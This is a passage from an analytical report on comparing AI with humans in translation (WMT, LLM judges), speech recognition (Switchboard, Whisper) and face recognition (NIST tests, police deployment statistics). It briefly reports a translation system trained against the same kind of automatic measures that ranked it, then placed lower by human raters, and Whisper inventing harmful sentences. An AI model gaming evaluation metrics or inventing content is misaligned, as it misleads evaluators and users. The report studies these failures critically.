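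Kocmi and colleagues add that their human translations, though professional, did not go through the checking that a sworn or published translation gets. A system that scores higher has therefore only been shown to outperform ordinary agency work. The comparison with people means very little for Maasai, a language spoken in Kenya and Tanzania. Gemini scored 9.8 out of 100 and the human translation 9.6, and many systems answered in Swahili instead.

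Literary texts got the highest scores and transcribed speech the lowest. The leading system for Estonian averaged 97 on literature and 71 on speech. The literary result doesn't show that machines have mastered translating novels, because the English sample was two chapters of an amateur story from a fan-fiction site, and the organisers had too few stories to select difficult ones. Raters looking for errors may also give full marks to a dull translation with none.

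### Ratings with more time, and the 2026 results

Popov and colleagues tested what happens when experts take their time rating translations from English into Russian, the language in which the machine's lead was largest in 2025. They hired 13 professional translators to rate the output of seven systems and the human reference from the previous year's competition, WMT24. WMT's own raters had spent a median of 34 seconds and found 0.65 errors per passage. The translators, using a new marking scheme, spent over six minutes and found 4.66. A second group, who had good English but were not required to have translation experience, used WMT's method and found 3.34, so most of the increase came from who the raters were and how long they took rather than from the new marking scheme.

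WMT's raters had put two machines ahead of the human translation on these passages. The experts' more careful ratings put the human translation level with the best machine, at 83.9 each, when they averaged accuracy and fluency. By weighted errors, two machines still beat the human translation. Popov and colleagues conclude that the best systems may have overtaken human translators in accuracy but still write less natural Russian. Most of the team work at Yandex, whose own system was among those rated, but it finished mid-table, so the study does not seem to promote the company.

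For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to have people rate nearly all submissions instead of using automatic scores to eliminate the weaker ones. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, recomputed the results from the published ratings for the 16 language pairs they had entered. Human translation from scratch came first among 44 systems. Human post-editing came second when scores were averaged over documents, but eighth, behind from-scratch translation and six systems, when they were averaged over passages. The averages don't all cover the same texts, because human versions existed for only six of the pairs. These included Icelandic, Estonian and Japanese, three of the languages in which people had also won in 2025. The first place for human translation therefore doesn't show that translators have regained the lead in Russian or Ukrainian.

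Comparisons on identical passages are more informative. Kanojia and colleagues entered a system that picked, for each document, one of 26 candidate translations by seven models. On passages translated both by the system and by humans working from scratch, the system scored 78.0 and the humans scored 83.7. The humans scored 14 points higher on speech, but there was no detectable difference on software menus and messages.

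Much of that last gap probably reflects the system's poor choices among candidate translations. Its spoken-language translations averaged 80 when it chose a candidate from GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 53 when it chose one from a weaker open model. The best models on their own would therefore trail human translators on speech by much less than 14 points. They still do worse on speech than on plain text. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 89 on text-only documents and 75 on those that came with a video or screenshot.

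### When AI does the judging

Human ratings arrive long after a model's release, and older automatic measures no longer distinguish between good systems, so developers increasingly use one language model to score another. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) tested how often several automatic measures picked the translation that people had rated best, out of eight for each text in WMT's 2025 test. A random guess would be right 12.5% of the time. On Chinese, the measure that agreed best with human ratings overall was right 14% of the time. GPT-5.4, asked to compare the translations in pairs, was right 20–22% of the time on Chinese and about 36% on Russian.

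People also find it hard to judge translations. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on Tencent's translation models, ten annotators with English degrees scored 651 translations between Chinese and English. Their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of about 16 points, compared with 3 points for repeated runs of an AI judge. When asked, in effect, which of two translations was better, the annotators agreed with a panel of experts 55% of the time on average, and the AI judge agreed with the panel 60% of the time. Small differences between top systems are therefore unreliable unless the test is large, whether the judges are people or AI.

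Developers can also train their systems against automatic judges, but not against human raters. Shy-hunyuan-MT, another Tencent system, came first in the 2025 automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human raters placed it well below the leaders in several of those pairs. Kocmi and colleagues point out that its developers had used similar automatic measures as a training signal.

AI judges may also misjudge human work. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an AI judge that placed post-edited translations first or second in every language where they appeared, but gave human translation from scratch an average rank of 13, in the middle of the table. Its developers suggested that the judge might simply be rating polished text above first drafts, and left the question to be settled by the human ratings. According to the figures that Kanojia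 and colleagues recomputed, people ranked translation from scratch above post-editing.

For the newest models, *Hy-MT3* reports only AI judges' scores on the WMT test. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored about 89 out of 100 on the 2026 texts, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 93. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was also one of the two judges, but a judge built on an OpenAI model put it in the top two as well, so favouritism does not fully explain its score. These scores don't show how the models compare with a human translator, because nobody put a human translation through the same judge. They do show a wide gap between products, since Microsoft Translator, which people have used for years, scored 67 on the same texts.

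A translation model with a high benchmark score can still make many errors. Tencent's previous model scored above 90 on translations into and out of English and Chinese in FLORES-200, a standard multilingual benchmark. On 5,000 samples from real use, 56% of its translations contained at least one accuracy problem, and 21% left something out or added something. Tencent's new model has 43% fewer samples with mistranslations. Benchmarks can also become too easy. *North Small Translate* (2026), from the AI company Cohere, describes WMT24++, a 2025 extension of the WMT24 test to 55 languages and dialects, as mostly "solved" by the best systems and much easier than the 2026 test.

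### Speeches at the United Nations

Some studies find that machines are still far behind humans. *Are AI translators ready to replace humans?*, a 2026 news agency report in The Star, answers "Not nearly". It is based on Gao and Wang's *A tale of two 'contexts'*, which compares ChatGPT-4o with human interpreters on Chinese speeches at the UN General Assembly between 2008 and 2023. There were 16 speeches, according to Asia Research News.

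Gao and Wang examined particular features of the translations' language instead of scoring their quality. These included pronouns that mark the speaker's relation to the audience and verbs such as "must" and "should". ChatGPT used more passive constructions and blander wording, even though the researchers had told it the speaker's position and the political background. This blurred who was responsible for what, which in diplomacy can matter more than an ordinary mistranslation.

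However, the comparison doesn't support the headline. The study uses the official English versions as its standard, so a machine can match them or differ from them but can hardly beat them. ChatGPT-4o also dates from 2024, and several generations of models have followed it. The study is more useful as evidence about a kind of text that WMT doesn't test, and about flat style, a weakness that Popov and colleagues also found in Russian.

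### The Switchboard claims

Speech recognition has a simpler measure, the word error rate defined earlier, but a transcript with a higher rate can be safer. Suppose a patient says "I take the small white pill every morning with food", which is ten words, and the software writes "I take small white pills every morning with the food". It dropped one word, changed one and added one, so the word error rate is 30%, though nobody would be misled. If its only error had been to write "evening" for "morning", the rate would be 10%, but the patient might take the pill at the wrong time.

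For decades researchers competed on Switchboard, a collection of phone calls in which American strangers talked about a set topic. A companion set, CallHome, contains calls between friends and relatives, who speak less carefully. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) compared transcripts of both sets from a professional transcription service with those from Microsoft's system. The system made slightly fewer errors on each set.

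IBM's researchers doubted that this was the best people could do. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) had several transcribers work independently on the same recordings, added a quality check, and reported the best result.

| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers (2016) | 5.9% | 11.3% |
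| Microsoft's system (2016) | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best transcriber (2017) | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system (2017) | 5.5% | 10.3% |

On CallHome, more careful transcribers made 40% fewer errors than those in Microsoft's comparison. This lowered the human error rate much more than a year of research had lowered the machines'. IBM's system was better than Microsoft's but further from parity, because it was measured against the new baseline. Later in 2017, Microsoft reported an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, the easier of the two tests, so the machine had matched IBM's best transcriber there within months. The 2017 claim did not cover CallHome's calls between friends and relatives.

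### Less tidy speech

Strangers who know they are being recorded are unusually cooperative speakers. In *WER we are and WER we think we are*, Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues (2020) tested three commercial recognisers on recordings of real, spontaneous conversations. The error rates were far higher than the best published benchmark results, which by then had fallen to 2–3% on some tests. A company that bought a recogniser because of those results would have found many more errors in its transcripts of customer calls than it expected.

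An average error rate can also hide differences between groups of speakers. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, a gap that a test set made up mostly of white speakers would have hidden almost entirely. The team traced the gap mainly to the part of the software that turns sound into words, which suggested that the systems had learned from too few recordings of Black speakers.

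Some errors are dangerous but too rare to affect the score much. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a disorder that affects speech. Whisper invented whole phrases or sentences in about 1% of the transcribed segments. The researchers classed 38% of these inventions as harmful, for example because they described violence that nobody had mentioned. Inventions were more common in the transcripts of people with aphasia, whose speech has longer pauses.

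If software transcribing a 4,000-word medical consultation adds a ten-word sentence about a drug the patient has never taken, the word error rate rises by a quarter of a percentage point. Dropping "the" eleven times would raise it more. Because the invented sentence is fluent, a doctor who skims the transcript has no reason to stop at it, whereas garbled words would look wrong.

Newer versions did not immediately fix the problem. WMT's organisers used Whisper-large-v3 to transcribe the spoken part of their 2025 test, but fell back on the older large-v2 where the newer version invented text or left out punctuation. Kocmi and colleagues think errors in the automatic transcripts are probably why speech was the hardest material to translate. The people who translated the Czech recordings first corrected the transcripts using the video, so part of their advantage over the machines came from listening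 rather than translating.

### Speech leaderboards since 2025

The best-known public comparison is now the Open ASR Leaderboard (ASR stands for automatic speech recognition). An updated version of *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) reports that the leaderboard covered 86 models from 26 organisations on 12 datasets on 27 March 2026. The leaderboard puts all transcripts into the same format before scoring, so that a system doesn't lose points for writing "25" instead of "twenty-five". It has separate tracks for English, for long recordings, and for German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on how much evidence claims of record results need, the leaderboard was a response to the best systems becoming hard to tell apart on short English clips.

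The leaderboard also reports speed, as the number of seconds of audio a system transcribes per second of computing. A live captioning service may reasonably prefer a fast model to one with a slightly lower error rate. In July 2025 the leader on the English track, Nvidia's Canary-Qwen-2.5B, had an average word error rate of 5.6%. This figure isn't comparable to Microsoft's similar Switchboard result from 2016, because it averages over several kinds of recording, including meetings and earnings calls. The leaderboard's creators conclude that no model is best at everything and that word error rate alone is not enough.

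The published measures would not reveal the problems that Koenecke and her colleagues found. An average over datasets doesn't show whether one group of speakers gets twice as many errors as another, and an invented sentence counts the same as a few missing articles. Six European languages are also a narrow range compared with WMT, which in 2025 had people rate translations into Bhojpuri and Maasai.

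### Which gaps later systems closed

Both of Microsoft's claims were accurate for the particular test used, but they did not hold in general because each test favored the machine. The speech test included calls between strangers, which are easier to transcribe than calls between friends, and compared the machine with an ordinary transcription service, which made more errors than IBM's best transcriber. The translation test included translated Chinese, which is easier to translate than original Chinese, and relied on crowd workers reading single sentences, who missed errors that professional translators noticed in whole documents.

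Some of these objections are weaker now. Raters in WMT's 2025 competition worked with whole documents and original source texts, and machines still beat the human translation in nine of 15 language pairs. The 2018 retests evaluated systems that are now outdated, so they don't show that current machines can't match professional translators. The objection about raters has held up better. When Popov and colleagues gave professionals enough time, the human translation matched the best machine overall, though not on errors.

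In speech recognition, a second attempt at human parity succeeded on Switchboard, but that result is weak evidence of performance on the harder recordings. Running today's recognisers on the interviews that Koenecke and colleagues used in 2020 would show how much of the 16-point gap between groups remains. A lower average error rate on a leaderboard can't show this, since the average can fall while the gap stays the same.

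## Independent tests of face recognition

Tencent could train its translation system to score well on automatic measures much like the ones that later ranked it. Face recognition companies have less opportunity to do this, because the best-known test of their software, run by the US standards agency NIST, uses photographs they never see. Since 2014, the best system's misses in that test have fallen from about one search in 25 to fewer than one in a thousand, though only on good photographs.

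### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

Face recognition is used for verification (one-to-one matching), as in unlocking a phone, and for identification (one-to-many search), as in checking a watchlist. In both, a false match occurs when photographs of two different people score above the similarity threshold, and a miss occurs when two photographs of the same person score below it.

Suppose a face recognition system compares photographs of Anna taken on different days and gives them similarity scores between 60 and 95, while strangers who resemble her score up to 70. If the system requires a score of 75 for a match, it rejects every stranger but also misses some photographs of Anna. Lowering the threshold to 55 catches all her photographs but also matches some of the strangers. No threshold avoids both errors, because the two ranges of scores overlap.

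The right threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of error. If a phone fails to unlock, its owner can try again, but a false match may let a thief in. A detective with a picture from a security camera may accept dozens of false matches to find one suspect. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) separates these uses. For investigations, the threshold is zero, so the software always returns a list of the most similar faces, even if the person is not in the database, and someone has to review each list. For a watchlist or an entry gate, the threshold is high and staff look only at the exceptions.

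### Why a larger database yields more false matches

If each comparison with a stranger has a probability *f* of producing a false match, and the comparisons are independent, a search of *N* strangers produces at least one false match with probability

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^N$$

which is close to *Nf* when *Nf* is small. The table takes *f* as one in a million.

| People in database | Chance of at least one false match | Average false matches per search |
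|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| 12 million | over 99.9% | 12 |

Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that software from Iris ID missed 1.08% of true matches between border photographs at a false match rate of one in a million, which put it 112th among more than 350 entries. That false match rate is respectable for checking a passport, but at the same rate, each search of 12 million people would return about a dozen strangers.

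Operators of large databases therefore need a much stricter threshold. In a later NIST report, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021) calculated that limiting false alarms to one in 400 searches of 12 million people means allowing only about one false match in five billion comparisons. Some developers adjust the scores automatically as the database grows, so the operator doesn't have to reset the threshold, but the trade-off remains.

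### How NIST runs its tests

Developers send NIST a compiled program, which NIST runs on its own computers without seeing how it works. NIST does not train or adjust the program, and the developers do not get the test photographs. This resembles ordinary use, since police forces and border agencies rarely hand their databases to a supplier.

NIST's main set in 2019 contained 26.6 million police mugshots of 12.3 million people. NIST also had 3.2 million webcam pictures, 200,000 profile views, and 2.5 million photographs by journalists and amateurs. The last group came from the internet, so developers could have seen some of those photographs, though they did not know which ones NIST had chosen. By 2021 Grother and colleagues had added visa-style portraits, photographs from airport immigration lanes, and pictures from self-service kiosks for registered travellers.

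The kiosk pictures were much harder for the programs than mugshots. Faces ran off the edge of the frame or tilted down, whereas most mugshots are taken with an attendant present who can ask people to look up. Even the more accurate programs often failed on over 20% of the kiosk pictures.

Ageing also makes faces harder to recognise. Grother and colleagues searched for 3.1 million adults using photographs taken up to 18 years after the first. Ageing raised miss rates considerably more than enlarging the database to 12 million people did. The best programs made fewer errors after 18 years than mid-ranked ones made after four, so a buyer's choice of supplier can matter more than the age of the photographs.

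### Miss rates from 2014 to 2026

In NIST's 2014 results, the best program failed to put the right person first in 4.1% of searches among 1.6 million people, as Biometric Update's *NEC's face recognition technology tops NIST testing again* reported. NIST put the improvement since 2010 at up to 30%. Programs improved far more over the next four years, and in NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018), only 0.2% of searches failed, according to Machine Design. After talking to developers, NIST attributed the gains to deep convolutional neural networks, which learn from examples what features of an image to use.

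In 2019, the most accurate software failed to rank the right person first among 12 million people in 0.14% of searches, with several photographs of each person on file. NIST staff inspected the errors and attributed some of them to profile views filed as frontal portraits, pictures that did not show a face, and clerical mistakes about who was who. Correcting for these lowered the rate to 0.12%.

However, ranking the right person first is an easy test to pass, because the software always ranks some face first, even when the match is weak. NIST also found in 2019 that for at least 5% of images, the right person often came first but with a score so low that a stranger might have scored as high. An operator who gets a weak top score for an unidentified man cannot tell whether the software has found him or only the most similar of 12 million strangers, so somebody has to compare the faces. A police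 force with trained reviewers loses little by having to do this, but an agency that wants to run searches without staff has to set a minimum score, which rejects the weak true matches.

In 2021, Grother and colleagues tested face recognition programs with the match threshold set so high that only one in every 1,000 searches for people not in the database produced a false alarm. The two best programs missed 3–5% of the people who were in the database, and all the others missed more than 8%. Some misses came from poor photographs and ageing. The threshold had to be so high partly because of twins and lookalikes, and because a few people were in the database under two identities. If a search finds one of these people under their other name, the software is right but NIST counts a false match.

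| NIST results | People searched | What counted as a miss | Best miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.6 million | Right person not first | 4.1% |
| 2019 | 12 million | Right person not first | 0.14% |
| 2021 | 12 million | Score below a threshold allowing 1 false alarm per 1,000 searches | 3–5% (best two) |
| February 2026 | 12 million | Score below a threshold | 0.06% |

The last figure comes from a press release by the Japanese company NEC (2026), whose software ranked first in NIST's results of 13 February 2026. NEC does not give the false alarm rate. In slides for a 2025 conference at NIST, the vendor ROC quoted NIST's mugshot results at three false alarms per 1,000 searches. If NEC's figure uses the same limit, it is not directly comparable with the 3–5% from 2021, because misses in 2021 rose steeply only at limits stricter than about one false alarm per 400 searches. Even so, a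 miss rate of 0.06% at any reasonably strict threshold would mean that the weak scores NIST found in 2019 have almost disappeared for the best software on good mugshots.

NEC's lead did not last. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French competitor, announced in August that it had come first in NIST's newest mugshot results and had cut its errors on border photographs by more than 40% since 2025. Singal (2026) reported in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* that the gaps between vendors were narrowing. In its slides, ROC described the benchmarks as "getting saturated" and asked whether some of the remaining photographs are so bad that a system should get credit for rejecting them.

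### Differences between demographic groups

The same threshold can produce more false matches for one group than for another. This happens if, for example, software gives two unrelated Black women higher similarity scores, on average, than two unrelated white men. NIST's 2019 study covered nearly 200 programs and more than 18 million images, and found differences in accuracy between groups in most of the programs. In one-to-one matching, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. But the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* notes that in one-to-many search, the differences in false positives were "undetectable" for the most accurate programs.

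The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested software for the police with this problem in mind. Its *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023) examined the NEC software that London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use on live camera feeds. Volunteers whose photographs were on a test watchlist walked past the cameras. At a threshold of 0.6, the software recognised 89% of them. With a watchlist of 10,000, it produced a false alert for about one passer-by in 6,000. With a watchlist of 1,000, the rate was about one in 60,000, consistent with the arithmetic above.

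At a threshold of 0.6, the NPL found no statistically significant difference in false alerts between ethnic groups. At lower thresholds, Black people set off significantly more false alerts than white or Asian people. Raising the threshold reduces the harm, since fewer people of any group face a false alert, but it also leaves so few false alerts that the test could miss a real difference. Microsoft's claim of parity in translation had the same weakness, since it also relied on failing to find a difference.

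The NPL's later tests covered retrospective searches, in which police compare a picture from a crime scene with photographs of people they have arrested. Police forces and other agencies run about 25,000 such searches a month on the UK's Police National Database, which holds some 19 million custody images. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the NPL's results, the software then in use, made by Cognitec, returned the right person in over 99% of searches for people who were in the test database. In some circumstances, it was also more likely to wrongly include people from certain groups in its results.

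At a low threshold setting, the NPL's full report gives false positive rates of 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, so a comparison by ethnicity alone would have missed how concentrated the errors were among Black women. Police policy requires a trained operator and an investigating officer to check every candidate, but they see only the faces the software returns.

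The Home Office has bought a replacement from IDEMIA. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the NPL's test, the NPL found that this software can search accurately at settings with no significant demographic variation. The public will benefit only if police forces use those settings. Elsewhere, Singal (2026) reported in September, in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, that differences between groups persist in NIST's one-to-one results.

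### Tests with cameras and moving people

NIST's main test starts with a photograph, but a deployed system has to take one first. The US Department of Homeland Security therefore tests cameras and software together at its Biometric Technology Rallies, which Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* describes as a simulated field test. At the 2020 rally, the department tested 60 combinations of camera and matching software with 582 volunteers, who walked through a mock checkpoint with and without face masks. Without masks, the median combination identified about 93% of people and the best about 100%. With masks, the median was 77% and the best 96%.

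The gap between the median and the best means that winners' press releases are a poor guide to how a typical system performs. Paravision's *Benchmarked performance for your peace of mind*, a page by one such winner, advertises 100% identification at the 2021 and 2022 rallies. A perfect score is also imprecise when only a few hundred people are tested, since software that recognises all of 600 volunteers could still have a true miss rate of up to about 0.5%, at the 95% confidence level. The volunteers also know that they are supposed to pass a camera, whereas a wanted person in the street has every reason to look down to avoid being recognised.

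NIST's own video test is closer to that situation. In *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025) ran software submitted in 2024 on the footage NIST had used in 2015.

| Footage | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 9% | 0% |
| People with luggage | 45% | 0% |
| Sports arena | 24% | 3% |
| Airport concourse | 35% | 5% |
| Public space | 26% | 1% |
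| Television journalism | 62% | 20% |

The rows can't be compared with one another because NIST allowed 200 false positives in the arena footage but only one at the boarding gate. The fall from 2015 to 2024 within each row is too large to dismiss easily, although some of the footage shows only about 50 people. The largest database held 48,000 people, far fewer than in the mugshot test. Biometric Update's *NIST report reveals the difficulties of identifying faces in video images* explains that NIST limited the database size in its original test because poor video images make recognition less accurate.

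Hom and colleagues also added footage from long-range cameras and drones. The software could recognise cooperative people at 300 metres, even through turbulent air, with a database of 48,000 and a false alarm rate of 1%. Accuracy fell sharply at 650 metres and beyond.

### People compared with machines

The first claims that software recognised faces as well as people were based on a much easier test. In that test, Labeled Faces in the Wild, the task is to decide whether two photographs show the same person, using a collection of about 13,000 news photographs, mostly of public figures. *DeepFace* (Taigman, Yang and colleagues at Facebook, 2014) reported 97.35% accuracy, just short of a human score of 97.53%. Another team passed the human score within months.

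The human score came from people who saw tightly cropped faces. People who saw the whole photograph scored 99.2%, perhaps helped by hair, clothes and background. The choice of human baseline mattered as much here as in speech recognition. NIST called the benchmark "an easy task" because it allows so many false matches. If DeepFace's errors were evenly split between false matches and missed matches, it would have wrongly matched about 2.65% of pairs of strangers. Someone checked against a watchlist of 10,000 strangers would then match about 265 of them.

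Jonathon Phillips of NIST and colleagues ran a harder comparison in *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Algorithms* (2018). They chose 20 difficult pairs of photographs and asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how sure they were that each pair showed the same person. The forensic examiners, who compare faces professionally and sometimes testify in court, had three months and could use their usual tools. The study also included "super-recognisers", who have an unusual natural talent for recognising faces but may have no training.

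The score is the probability that a randomly chosen pair of images of the same person gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen pair of images of different people, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1.

| Group or software | Median score |
|---|---|
| Best software (2017) | 0.96 |
| Forensic face examiners | 0.93 |
| Super-recognisers | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
| Students | 0.68 |
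| Software from 2015 | 0.68 |

In two years the software improved from the level of students to slightly above that of the typical examiner. But individual examiners varied widely, and 20 pairs are too few to show whether a difference of 0.03 is real. More usefully, averaging one examiner's ratings with those of the best software was more accurate than averaging two examiners' ratings, presumably because the person and the software made different mistakes. Examiners do seem to look at faces in their own way. Breeden (2026), in *The ears have it in NIST’s facial recognition research*, reports that they can often identify someone from one or two features and like to start with the ears.

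Much of this gain may not carry over to police work. Phillips and colleagues combined judgments that the person and the software had made separately, whereas a police operator sees faces that the software has already picked out. Those faces are also harder to tell apart than most pairs, since a search of millions of people finds the strangers who look most like the suspect. The study's software is also nine years old, and the best programs now make so few errors on good photographs that a person may add little. People probably add more on poor pictures, where the software's scores are weak.

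### The case against the test scores

In *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores*, the Oxford researchers Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025) argue that near-perfect results in NIST's tests are weak evidence of how well face recognition works for surveillance in a street or a stadium. They cite wrongful police stops and an arrest that followed misidentifications, and give three reasons why the tests might not have predicted these errors.

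The researchers' main complaint about image quality is that NIST uses clear, still pictures. They acknowledge the webcam images but consider them too easy, since cameras in real use have to deal with rain, crowds, sunglasses and blur. This is a fair criticism of the mugshot figures that vendors advertise, but less fair to NIST, which had published the kiosk results four years earlier and presented its new video results four months before the essay appeared. NIST's harder tests support the researchers' complaint. The Bipartisan Policy Center found that 233 of 503 programs were over 99% accurate when comparing posed photographs with visa photographs, but none were when comparing unposed photographs with kiosk pictures.

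Software has also become less sensitive to bad pictures. Singal (2026) reported in *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* that a poor quality score did not always predict a failed match in tests by NIST, Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency. A buyer therefore can't judge performance from the camera's quality alone, and needs a test with pictures from that camera.

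The objection about database size has been answered less fully. Canmetin and colleagues note that some systems search hundreds of millions of faces from the internet, while NIST's largest search in 2026 still covers 12 million people. At a fixed threshold, going from 12 million to 300 million would multiply false matches by 25. Grother and colleagues found that misses rise only slowly as a database grows to 12 million, but that trend may not continue in larger databases, which contain more lookalikes.

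Canmetin and colleagues criticise the NPL's 2023 study for including too few people aged 12 to 18 and nobody younger, although police cameras also scan children. The 2025 tests found large differences by ethnicity and sex, which led the Home Office to replace the software. But those tests used a method and dataset similar to the 2023 study's, so they probably added little evidence about children. The researchers also want independent researchers to have secure access to data from real deployments, because no test with volunteers can show what officers do after a wrong match.

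## Police and border records of face recognition in use

Some police forces publish records of their face recognition deployments, and those of London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) are among the most detailed. The Met first used the technology about ten years ago and began using it operationally in 2020, according to *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026), a critical report by a Green member of the London Assembly. The cameras usually sit on a van, and officers nearby decide whether to stop a person who sets off an alert.

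### How one error rate can give opposite results

In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police's cameras scanned 3,147,436 faces and produced 2,077 alerts, 10 of them false. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives the false alert rate as 0.0003% of all faces scanned. As a share of alerts, the rate is 0.48%, about 1,500 times as high. The 0.0003% rate is roughly the chance that an innocent person sets off an alert by walking past, while an officer deciding whether to stop somebody needs the 0.48% rate.

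Two other forces had similar error rates per face but very different results per alert. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) mentions a five-month trial in Western Australia that led to 122 arrests and nine false alerts. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) describes a British Transport Police pilot that produced one false alert and found nobody on the watchlist.

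| | Met, year to September 2025 | Western Australia, 2026 | British Transport Police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 3,147,436 | 1,380,882 | over 330,000 |
| Alerts | 2,077 | 292 | 1 |
| False alerts | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| False alerts per million faces | 3.2 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Correct alerts per million faces | 657 | 205 | 0 |
| Share of alerts that were false | 0.48% | 3.08% | 100% |

The explanation is the base rate, meaning how common watchlisted people are in the crowd. Let *w* be their share of the people passing, *h* the chance that the software recognises one of them, and *f* the chance that anyone else sets off a false alert. Then

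$$\text{share of alerts that are false} = \frac{f(1-w)}{f(1-w) + hw}$$

If *f* is three in a million, about 0.5% of alerts are false when the cameras correctly flag 657 people per million, and about 3% are false when they correctly flag 100. If nobody on the watchlist walks past, every alert is false, however good the software is.

*MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), the Metropolitan Police's log, lists eight deployments around Notting Hill on 30 and 31 August, the days of the Carnival. The cameras scanned about 293,000 faces and produced one false alert, similar to the results of the railway pilot. But they also produced 220 alerts that the Met counts as correct, and officers made 129 arrests. The results differed almost entirely in the number of correct alerts, possibly because the transport police used a much shorter watchlist, few wanted people used those stations, or the software missed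 them.

In Western Australia, the ratio of false to correct alerts was nearly seven times the Met's. Western Australia had about a third as many correct alerts per face and twice as many false ones. The difference in false alerts could easily be chance, since it compares nine false alerts with ten. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated their error rate. Dividing false alerts by the number of alerts instead of the number of faces makes that rate more than 4,000 times higher.

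### What changed between 2019 and 2026

In 2019, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex independently reviewed the Met's early face recognition trials and could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct. Some of the other 34 may also have been correct, because officers never checked the identity of some of those people. In early 2020, the Met's cameras at Oxford Circus scanned 8,600 faces and produced eight alerts, of which only one was correct, according to The Verge Today's *London's Metropolitan Police scanned 8,600 people's faces without their consent last week*.

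The same arithmetic helps explain the improvement since then. At Oxford Circus there were about 814 false alerts and 116 correct ones per million faces. By 2024–25, false alerts had fallen about 250-fold and correct alerts had risen about sixfold. If only the correct alerts had changed, more than half of all alerts would still be false, compared with about 3% if only the false alerts had changed. The Oxford Circus rates are a weak baseline because they come from one deployment with one correct alert, but better-chosen locations and watchlists full of local suspects clearly can't account for most of the change.

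False alerts per face depend on the software, the threshold, the quality of the pictures and the size of the watchlist. Watchlist size probably did not lower the rate, since longer lists produce more false matches and the Met's 2026 lists contain roughly 15,000 to 19,000 people. The software did improve over the period, as NIST found when it ran 2024 programs on its 2015 video footage.

The threshold also seems to matter a great deal. The NPL's 2023 test implies about one false alert per 3,500 passers-by at a threshold of 0.6 with a watchlist of 17,000. At that rate, the Met would have had some 1,300 false alerts between 6 January and 16 October 2026, when its cameras scanned about 4.65 million faces, but it logged 17. The threshold was 0.64 for every logged deployment. This small increase may explain much of the gap, though the software or the way the Met counts faces and alerts may also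 differ from the test. Separating the effect of better software from that of a stricter threshold would require running the old software on today's footage at today's settings.

The alerts in the 2026 log add up to about 2,880. Of these, 0.6% were false, or 3.7 false alerts per million faces scanned. A few rows contain arithmetic errors, but the rates are close to the previous year's. The Met was scanning faces at nearly twice the previous year's pace. This growth shows that the force likes the technology, but the error rates don't indicate that the technology improved.

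The log also lists about 50 alerts as correct but unconfirmed by officers, and none as false but unconfirmed. The Met therefore counted every alert as correct when the identity remained unconfirmed. At worst, if all 50 were wrong, the share of false alerts would be about 2.3% instead of 0.6%, still far lower than in 2019.

### What happened after an alert

The Met made 962 arrests from its 2,077 alerts in the year to September 2025. A correct alert does not always lead to an arrest, because the watchlist includes people who are under court orders but not wanted. In one case, officers in Lewisham checked a registered sex offender's phone after an alert and found a browsing app that his court order prohibited, and he went to prison. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports an objection from the campaign group Big Brother Watch that most of the people flagged were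 not wanted for arrest.

None of that year's 10 false alerts led to an arrest. Officers did not stop four of the people wrongly identified and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. But Shaun Thompson, whom the cameras misidentified in February 2024, called the experience "intimidating" and joined a legal challenge. The Met has since won a judicial review of its use of the technology, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*.

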